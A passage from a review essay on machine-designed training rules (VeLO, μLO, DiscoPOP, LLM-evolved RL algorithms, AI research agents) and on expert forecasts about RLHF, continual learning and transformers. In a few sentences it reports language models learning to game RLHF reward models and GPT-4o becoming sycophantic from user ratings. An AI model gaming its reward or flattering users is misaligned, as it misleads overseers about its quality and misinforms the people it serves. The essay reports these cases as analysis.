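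The user must tell VeLO how many steps the run will last, and this setting also affected its results. With the true number, VeLO missed the training target for click prediction but reached the one for molecules. With three quarters of that number, the results were reversed. VeLO's extra calculation also slowed training in click prediction, where a step took 1.48 seconds, compared with 1.07 for NAdamW on the same hardware. For molecules, the difference was negligible.

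Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO's original test tasks resembled its training tasks more than the MLCommons jobs did. If so, VeLO transferred to the new jobs but lost most of its advantage. They tested only four jobs, none of which trains a language model.

### Cheaper optimizers and larger models

Later work has mostly tried to get more transfer from far less compute. In *μLO* (2024), Thérien, Joseph and colleagues addressed the fact that the right size for a weight change depends on the network's width. Suppose each input to a unit is about 1 and a training step moves every incoming weight by 0.01 in the same direction. With 128 inputs, the unit's output changes by about 1.28, but with 4,096 it changes by about 41, which would wreck the network. An optimizer trained only on narrow networks cannot learn to correct for this, so the researchers built the correction into its design, using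 a scaling theory already worked out for Adam.

The correction, a formula, greatly improved their optimizer and supplied some of what VeLO had not learned in 4,000 TPU-months of training. After about 100 GPU-hours of training, their optimizer matched or beat VeLO on networks much wider than those it had trained on. It also continued to work on networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long.

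Moudgil and colleagues went further in *Celo2* (2026). They trained an optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours and used it to pretrain a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as large as its training tasks. They report that VeLO had failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. This is the best evidence yet that a learned optimizer can transfer to language models. However, the machine only filled in a formula within a structure that people designed, and the optimizer's stability comes partly from human additions. It normalises its updates, and it can be combined with the step that Muon uses to even out the strengths of a gradient.

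Even if Celo2 transfers without breaking, it may not be faster than the best human-designed rules. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* compared carefully tuned rules at equal budgets and found that the fastest were all of Muon's general type. The benchmark included Lion, which was not among the fastest, but no learned neural optimizers. Developers could learn a good deal from testing Celo2 under the same conditions, at several model sizes up to a few billion parameters, and the test would be cheap by industry standards. So far they have little reason to switch, since even a learned optimizer that equalled Muon would be harder to understand and to repair when a large run goes wrong.

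### Language models that write the rule

A language model can write a training rule as a few lines of code, which people can read and edit. It also starts with what it learned about existing algorithms from its training text, whereas DiscoRL's meta-network and VeLO started from random weights. The usual loop resembles AlphaEvolve's, with a training run to score each proposed rule.

Lu, Holt and colleagues applied this to preference training in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024). They asked GPT-4 for alternatives to the loss function in DPO, trained a language model of 7 billion parameters with each working proposal, and scored its answers to a set of conversational questions. After about 100 proposals they settled on one they named DiscoPOP. If $x$ is the gap in implied reward between the answer people preferred and the one they rejected,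 the loss is

$$\ell(x) = \big(1-\sigma(x/\tau)\big)\log\!\left(1+e^{-x}\right) + \sigma(x/\tau)\, e^{-x}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

The first part is DPO's loss and the second is an exponential. When the model clearly misranks a pair, with a gap of −1, only DPO's loss counts, and the total is 1.31. When the ranking is clearly right, with a gap of 1, the exponential determines the total, which is 0.37 instead of the 0.31 DPO would give.

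Between those two regions, from a gap of about −0.12 to about 0.07, the loss goes up as the ranking improves. Training therefore pushes pairs in that range the wrong way, and some get stuck near −0.12. Every pair starts at a gap of 0, inside that range. A person would probably have rejected this function immediately, but it worked, perhaps because leaving a few pairs stuck makes training less sensitive to mistaken labels.

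DiscoPOP matched or slightly outperformed DPO on two related tasks outside the search, a different conversation test and summarising forum posts. On a third, writing positive film reviews, its results depended on the strength of the drift penalty. DiscoPOP is one of the few machine-designed training rules found by searching directly on language models. It still learns from preference data, so if such rules succeed, developers would use human comparisons differently but still need them.

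By 2025 researchers had several ways to search for a reinforcement learning rule but few comparisons between them. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training a neural network as the rule, compressing that network into a smaller one or a formula, and asking a language model to write the rule as code. The researchers tested the rules in both the original environments and new ones. Language models did well and needed few trials when the rule had a handful of inputs with clear meanings and the search could start from a known algorithm. They did worse when the rule had many inputs, where a trained network had the advantage. How well a rule transfers thus depends partly on the search method, and no method was best throughout.

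In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tested whether language models could produce substantially new training algorithms. They forbade the standard ingredients, including the usual value functions, and had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite or combine whole training procedures. They trained each candidate 25 times, five times in each of five environments. Each generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a ten-generation search used about 1,200 GPU-hours. They ran four searches.

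GPT-5.2's searches ended with scores between 0.65 and 0.69 out of 1, and Claude's between 0.37 and 0.47, so the researchers kept only GPT-5.2's two best rules. One of these learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the agent to imitate the plans. On the five environments outside the search, this rule beat PPO on two, tied on one and lost on two. In a simulated swimming task it scored 248 to PPO's 95. In a walking task it scored 1,604, compared with 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for SAC, another human-designed rule.

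Those results slightly overstate how well the evolved rules perform. The researchers retuned the rules' internal settings after the search and scored each training run by its best moment, although performance often fell afterwards. A user who needs a reliable agent at the end of training would see weaker performance. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are new combinations of known mechanisms, not fundamentally new ones. This matters little in practice, since most human-designed rules are also new combinations. But it suggests that forbidding the usual mechanisms isn't enough to make a language model produce rules very different from those in its training data.

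Reported gains are larger when the search can start from standard algorithms. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models modified SAC, PPO and DQN, and the modified algorithms outperformed the team's own versions of the originals on all 26 tasks listed. The median gain over SAC was about 40% across 17 tasks. Some of the largest gains are unreliable. In one robot task the average rose from 5 to 1,825, but the standard deviation was 1,875, so some runs must still have failed almost completely. These improvements also do not test transfer. Testing transfer would require freezing one evolved rule and running it on tasks that had no influence on it, as Oh and colleagues did with Disco57.

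### AI agents as researchers

In all these searches, people chose the problem, the tests and the part of the program that could change. A human researcher also has to decide what is worth trying and when to trust a result. Laboratories have begun to give agents this wider role, as in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, which work on AI safety.

Open-ended research is hard to judge because it has no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from NeurIPS work that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors, who were best placed to judge the work, rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol,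 had a similar outcome, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to one model.

Two case studies are a small sample, and researchers may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. Still, the pattern agrees with Anthropic's finding that Claude's suggestions beat those of researchers who had taken a wrong turn but seldom those of researchers who had chosen well. An agent that can build and run any experiment, but often pursues the wrong one, is most useful where a reliable score that takes little compute can correct it. Training rules only partly meet this condition, because small models can score them with little compute but, as Muon's shrinking advantage shows, not always reliably.

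## Expert forecasts and the record of earlier methods

AI agents can run experiments on training methods but often choose the wrong experiments, so people still decide which methods to pursue. Researchers' forecasts therefore partly describe what they plan to pursue. Several of the best-known forecasters also run or work for companies that would gain if they were right. Few of these forecasters name a result that would prove them wrong, although their arguments usually imply one.

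### Whether people should supply the reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They object that in RLHF an expert normally judges a proposed action before anyone knows what it leads to, so the system can't discover a good strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as a student's exam results for an AI tutor. People can still supply some of these rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

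Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a learned reward that combines many measurements and changes with the user's feedback. They have a neural network in mind, but a weighted sum is enough to see how it works:

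$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ are the measurements and $w_k$ their weights. A little human feedback can redirect a lot of automatic learning by changing these weights. Suppose a fitness assistant gives steps and sleep a weight of 0.5 each. A plan that gains 10 points on steps and loses 4 on sleep scores 3.0, and a gentler plan that gains 3 and 2 scores 2.5. The assistant learns the first plan, and the user complains of tiredness. If the complaint raises the weight on sleep to 0.6 and lowers the weight on steps to 0.4, the scores become 1.6 and 2.4, and the assistant learns the gentler plan instead.

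The proposal keeps a learned reward model from RLHF and adds an outer loop from meta-learning. But its feedback consists of ratings and complaints, so a developer could run the whole system without recording a single comparison between two outputs. In that case, the system would not meet even the minimum definition of RLHF.

Silver and Sutton probably go too far when they claim that agents trained on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. People can recognise better results than they could produce themselves, as Christiano and colleagues showed when they used human judgements to teach a simulated agent to do a backflip. This kind of training is limited by what judges can recognise, which is a serious problem mainly for work whose value appears much later. Grounded feedback, which comes from the consequences of an agent's actions, also has problems. Thumbs-up ratings from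 users who had received the answers helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

Both men have a stake in the forecast. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues this approach. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), has spent his career on reinforcement learning. Their forecast would be wrong if general AI systems arrived and still got most of their ability from human text and judgement.

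The allocation of compute has moved in the direction they predicted. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning took 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining would fall from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and outsiders can't check any of the numbers. Lambert also notes that developers rely heavily on AI graders where no automatic check exists. These graders also judge an output before its consequences are known.

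Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar view of RLHF earlier. In August 2024 he called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said developers can't run RLHF for long before the language model learns to game the reward model (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2024). The Decoder reports that he contrasted RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, which learned from whether it won. If DeepMind had used RLHF, he argued, people would have compared perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, and the program would have learned to reach positions that looked good to them. Karpathy regarded RLHF as a stopgap until ordinary reinforcement learning became feasible for language models.

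Part of that forecast came true quickly. OpenAI published its first results for the reasoning model o1 a month later, and by December 2025 Karpathy was calling verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). But he meant a stage added to the existing ones, and the successes were in areas such as mathematics and code. In 2024 he had asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article. Developers have mostly used AI judges for such tasks, and these are not objective either. His view would be wrong if developers found no better reward and still trained general AI systems for open-ended work mainly on people's preferences.

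Karpathy was running an education start-up when he made these remarks. He joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026), which also mentions his investments in start-ups. He therefore had less commercial interest in the question in 2024 than he did later.

Lambert expects human preferences to become more important again. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, from 2025, he sees a clearer path from verifiable rewards "back to human preferences again" than to ever longer checkable tasks. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Many reports could answer the same request well, and choosing the best is a matter of taste. He infers that OpenAI trained the tool on smaller browsing and programming tasks and did not score the finished reports.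 His November 2026 talk lists RLHF as one of three post-training methods, alongside imitation of example answers and verifiable rewards.

Lambert disagrees with Silver and Sutton mainly about whether developers can measure the result of a long piece of work without asking for anyone's opinion. Sales figures might measure an advertisement's success, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a legal strategy or a history book. Lambert would be wrong if systems trained only on such measurements pleased people as much as systems trained on preferences. He has a professional interest in RLHF because he wrote a textbook on it. He also runs Trillium Labs and argues that open post-training research needs more money.

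In *Jev CEO*, Almeida (2026), who helped to create RLHF and worked on InstructGPT, estimates that roughly all use of language models involves the method, yet he calls it an unexpected detour. He argues that pleasing a person is part of an assistant's job but irrelevant to software that runs unattended, which he thinks will matter more. He wants to reward calibrated decisions, meaning that decisions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

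A standard reward for calibration is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages −0.61 if it claims 70% and −1.39 if it claims 99%, so it scores higher by reporting its actual chance. A labeller comparing the two answers might well prefer the one that claims 99%. Almeida's company, TypeSafe, sells a product based on calibrated decisions and has not disclosed how it trains for them. If systems given ordinary preference training proved dependable when running unattended, that would be evidence against his forecast.

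### How systems will keep learning

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 models will improve mainly through deployment, by keeping what they learned in sessions that users approve.

His reason is that verifiable rewards need tasks that developers can both check and replay. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the same software. They can't all practise buying things on a real shop's website, because the shop would detect and block them. Developers also can't rerun an election or a company's founding, so he expects models to learn such skills only from scarce experience on the job.

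One speculative remedy, which Patel calls dreaming, is for a model to build a simulation of its user's work and train in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice at a new Atari game after each had played for two hours, because it simulates dozens of moves for every real one. But an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. If dreaming worked, machines would design training environments, as Clune proposed.

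Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress*, expected laboratories to release something they call continual learning in 2026, but thought the human-level version might take another 5 to 10 years. This is compatible with the 2027 forecast if the 2027 system is an early version. The 2027 forecast would be wrong if that year ended without a leading model whose weights change as a result of individual users' work.

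Lambert's essay suggests a way to misjudge that test. He expects developers to run reinforcement learning for longer and periodically release new versions from the same run. This would look like continual learning from the outside, but the model would not be learning from each user's work. He regards real continual learning on top of language models as an unpredictable scientific breakthrough, and he is wary of it because a company could use it to learn how to hold people's attention.

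Patel earns money from sponsors. One of them, Labelbox, sponsored his interview with Karpathy. Labelbox sells training data and might sell less if models learned mainly from deployment, so this forecast doesn't obviously serve its interests.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that pretraining gives a model knowledge and, separately, builds internal circuits that can learn from context. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", because he thinks models rely on memory when they should reason. This is a forecast that meta-learning will last as a by-product of pretraining, and it would fail if removing the knowledge also removed the ability to learn. Karpathy based his ten-year estimate for AGI mostly on intuition from some 15 years in the field, and agents have improved a great deal since the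 interview.

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, thinks language models are the wrong foundation altogether. The magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considers them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

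$$(1-e)^n$$

If a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000. The weakness of this argument is its assumption that errors are irreversible. If the model notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the 10,000-token answer is right 90% of the time. Reasoning models check their steps, and agents now finish tasks far longer than the argument seems to allow.

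LeCun's other argument, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is harder to dismiss. He proposes a system that learns a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms, and then chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers would build in the basic costs, and a trainable critic would estimate future ones. The system would use reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan failed, which leaves little room for RLHF in its present form.

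A general AI system built mainly on a language model would prove LeCun wrong, although people would argue about whether a model with tools, images and a memory is still a language model. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, so he now competes with the approach he criticises.

### Who will design the algorithms

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, described in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), bears most directly on machine-designed algorithms. The company claims to have reached an earlier goal, a research "intern" that handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. An intern can test an update rule that somebody suggests, but a researcher would also decide which rules to test, so reaching the target would probably make machine-designed algorithms much more common.

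OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target for an automated researcher while the next models still train with rules that people wrote, in which case the forecast for machine-designed rules would have failed. An automated researcher might find that better data, faster code or new training environments improve models sooner than a replacement for AdamW or Muon would. It might even recommend more human comparisons. OpenAI will have missed its target if people still have to choose the questions and rescue failed projects in March 2028. The company sells access to its models and depends on investors, so an ambitious date helps it whether or not the date proves accurate.

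In his December 2025 essay, Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. He also points out that laboratories don't need to teach a model to make slides in order to automate a top researcher. Because they pay for such training, he concludes that they must expect their models to generalise poorly.

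Neither point is decisive. A laboratory may teach a model to make slides simply because customers will pay for it. A search can also produce an ability that was absent at the start, as when DiscoRL's meta-network began with random weights and ended as a strong learning rule for games. Patel's doubt is more persuasive for research without a reliable score, where agents have done badly.

Silver and Sutton fall between these positions. They expect systems to discover ways of reasoning that work better than human language, but they also expect researchers to revive and improve classic parts of reinforcement learning, such as value functions and exploration. On that view, people would still design much of the learning, although Silver co-authored DiscoRL. Karpathy's job at Anthropic also combines human and machine work. Observer reports that he is building a team to use Claude to speed up pretraining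 research, so people will direct the search there too.

### What surveys and forecasting platforms ask

Combining many experts' forecasts might correct for their individual stakes, but the published forecasts are only loosely related to training methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. "Current approaches" could mean pretraining, the transformer or RLHF, so it is unclear which of them the respondents expected to be abandoned. They also answered before most of the progress in agents.

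On a question open in October 2024 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, forecasters gave a 65% chance that important research on reducing the data needed for pretraining would appear before 2026. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a play-money market, stood at 51%. Neither question covers RLHF, meta-learning or who designs update rules. Such a question would be hard to settle because developers rarely disclose where their preference data came from or which optimizer they used.

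### What happened to six earlier methods

History offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the future. The six methods here were all prominent in their day and come from different parts of the field:

| Method | Prominent work | Fate by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | Lasted as practised |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | Mostly an ingredient |
| Recurrent networks | 1997 | Ingredient |
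| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 2006 | Disappeared |
| Adam | 2014 | Lasted with small changes |
| PPO | 2017 | Ingredient |

Backpropagation calculates how each weight in a network affects the network's error by working backwards from the output. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Changing each weight slightly and measuring the result would instead take a billion extra runs for a network with a billion weights. Nobody has found another method that trains large networks as well with similarly little computation. Adam has lasted because it works tolerably on almost any network, but Muon has begun to replace it.

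Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights across an image, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has 9 weights, while connecting every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every pixel of the next layer would take 2.5 billion. Having so few weights was essential when images and computing power were scarce. With much more data, transformers could learn most of what the assumption had provided. Small vision systems still use convolutional networks, and a vision transformer usually begins with a simple convolution that cuts the image into patches.

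Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory of fixed size. Transformers replaced them partly because each recurrent step has to wait for the one before, which slows training, and partly because the memory can't hold everything. According to Ahead of AI's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, the transformer took attention from improved recurrent networks and dropped the recurrence. *Chapter 40*, from a university course, lists other older parts in the original transformer, including the Adam optimizer.

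Recurrence then came back, so a 2020 forecast that it was dead would have been wrong within five years. Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, explain that recurrent layers with a fixed-size memory need less computation but recall details poorly, so developers mix them with full attention. Ai2 found that its Olmo Hybrid beat transformers most clearly on words that carry meaning and on working out whom a pronoun refers to. The advantage almost vanished when the next word repeated earlier text, which attention can look up.

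Layer-by-layer pretraining trained a deep network one layer at a time, without labels, before training the whole network. It helped because the error signal shrank as it passed back through the layers. The activation functions then in use could pass on at most a quarter of the signal, so after ten layers less than a millionth might remain. Better starting weights and functions such as ReLU largely solved this problem, and by about 2012 few researchers needed the method. The broader idea of learning from unlabelled data first is now the basis of every large language model, so whether the method has disappeared depends on how narrowly one defines it.

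PPO limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. InstructGPT used PPO, but DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO, which keeps this limit and drops PPO's separate network for predicting rewards. Dropping the network saves much more computation than dropping the limit would. Some developers have similarly kept RLHF's preference data while abandoning its reinforcement learning.

Two of the six methods lasted more or less as practised, three survive mainly as parts of other methods and one disappeared. If the six were independent draws from a larger population of methods, a 95% confidence interval for the share that lasts as practised would run from about 4% to 78%, which is too wide to be of much use. The six also aren't independent, since PPO normally relies on both Adam and backpropagation.

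The choice of methods also makes the past record look better than it was. People remember these six because they succeeded, while thousands of other published methods never became popular. Adding six that attracted attention and then faded, such as capsule networks and Hessian-free optimisation, would cut the share that lasted from a third to a sixth. Famous methods are a fair comparison for RLHF and in-context learning because both have already been widely adopted. Learned optimizers and DiscoRL, which few developers use, are closer to the forgotten methods.

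Why each earlier method lasted or faded is more useful to know than how many lasted. Layer-by-layer pretraining made up for a shortage that later ended, and convolution's main advantage was greatest when data was scarce. RLHF makes up for two shortages. Developers once had no AI judge good enough to replace a human labeller, but for many tasks they now do. They also lack information about what people want from new kinds of work, which more computing power alone won't provide. This suggests that RLHF will last as an ingredient of general AI systems, though it is easy to find a pattern in six cases after the fact.

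The field's history also gives reason to doubt expert consensus. When Karpathy began, neural networks were "a niche little subject on the side", and he now thinks OpenAI's early concentration on games was a misstep. He counts two or three shifts in about 15 years that made the whole field look different. If such shifts arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within ten years is 74% to 86%. Another such shift would cast doubt on forecasts based on today's methods, including Karpathy's.

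### The bet on transformers

Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle made a public bet on whether a transformer-like model would still lead on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* follows the same question. Frankle, then chief scientist of MosaicML, bet that it would. Rush, whom Potts introduces in *Podcast episode* as a Cornell Tech professor and a researcher at Hugging Face, bet against it.

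*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, from March 2026, cites a survey that found no architecture other than the transformer among the ten best models on major benchmarks, although the paper argues that a successor will come. Forecasts also moved toward transformers. A Metaculus question with nearly the same wording, by the users will_aldred and elifland, stood at 72% in October 2024, with 13 forecasters. It was at 90% in February 2025 and 98% that November, when it still had only 19 forecasters. Manifold's traders were less certain, at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One of them stopped betting against transformers because he expected researchers to give up the search for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

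Frankle's side looks likely to win, but hybrid models could cause a dispute. Rush told a trader that a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, counts as a transformer if the experts do. Hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent layers, are harder to classify. Under the rules of the market on the first general AI system, linear attention counts as attention, but someone could reasonably call the same layer recurrent.

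The outcome will have little effect on RLHF, because the method doesn't depend on the architecture. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has a hybrid architecture, and its chat teacher still went through several rounds of RLHF.
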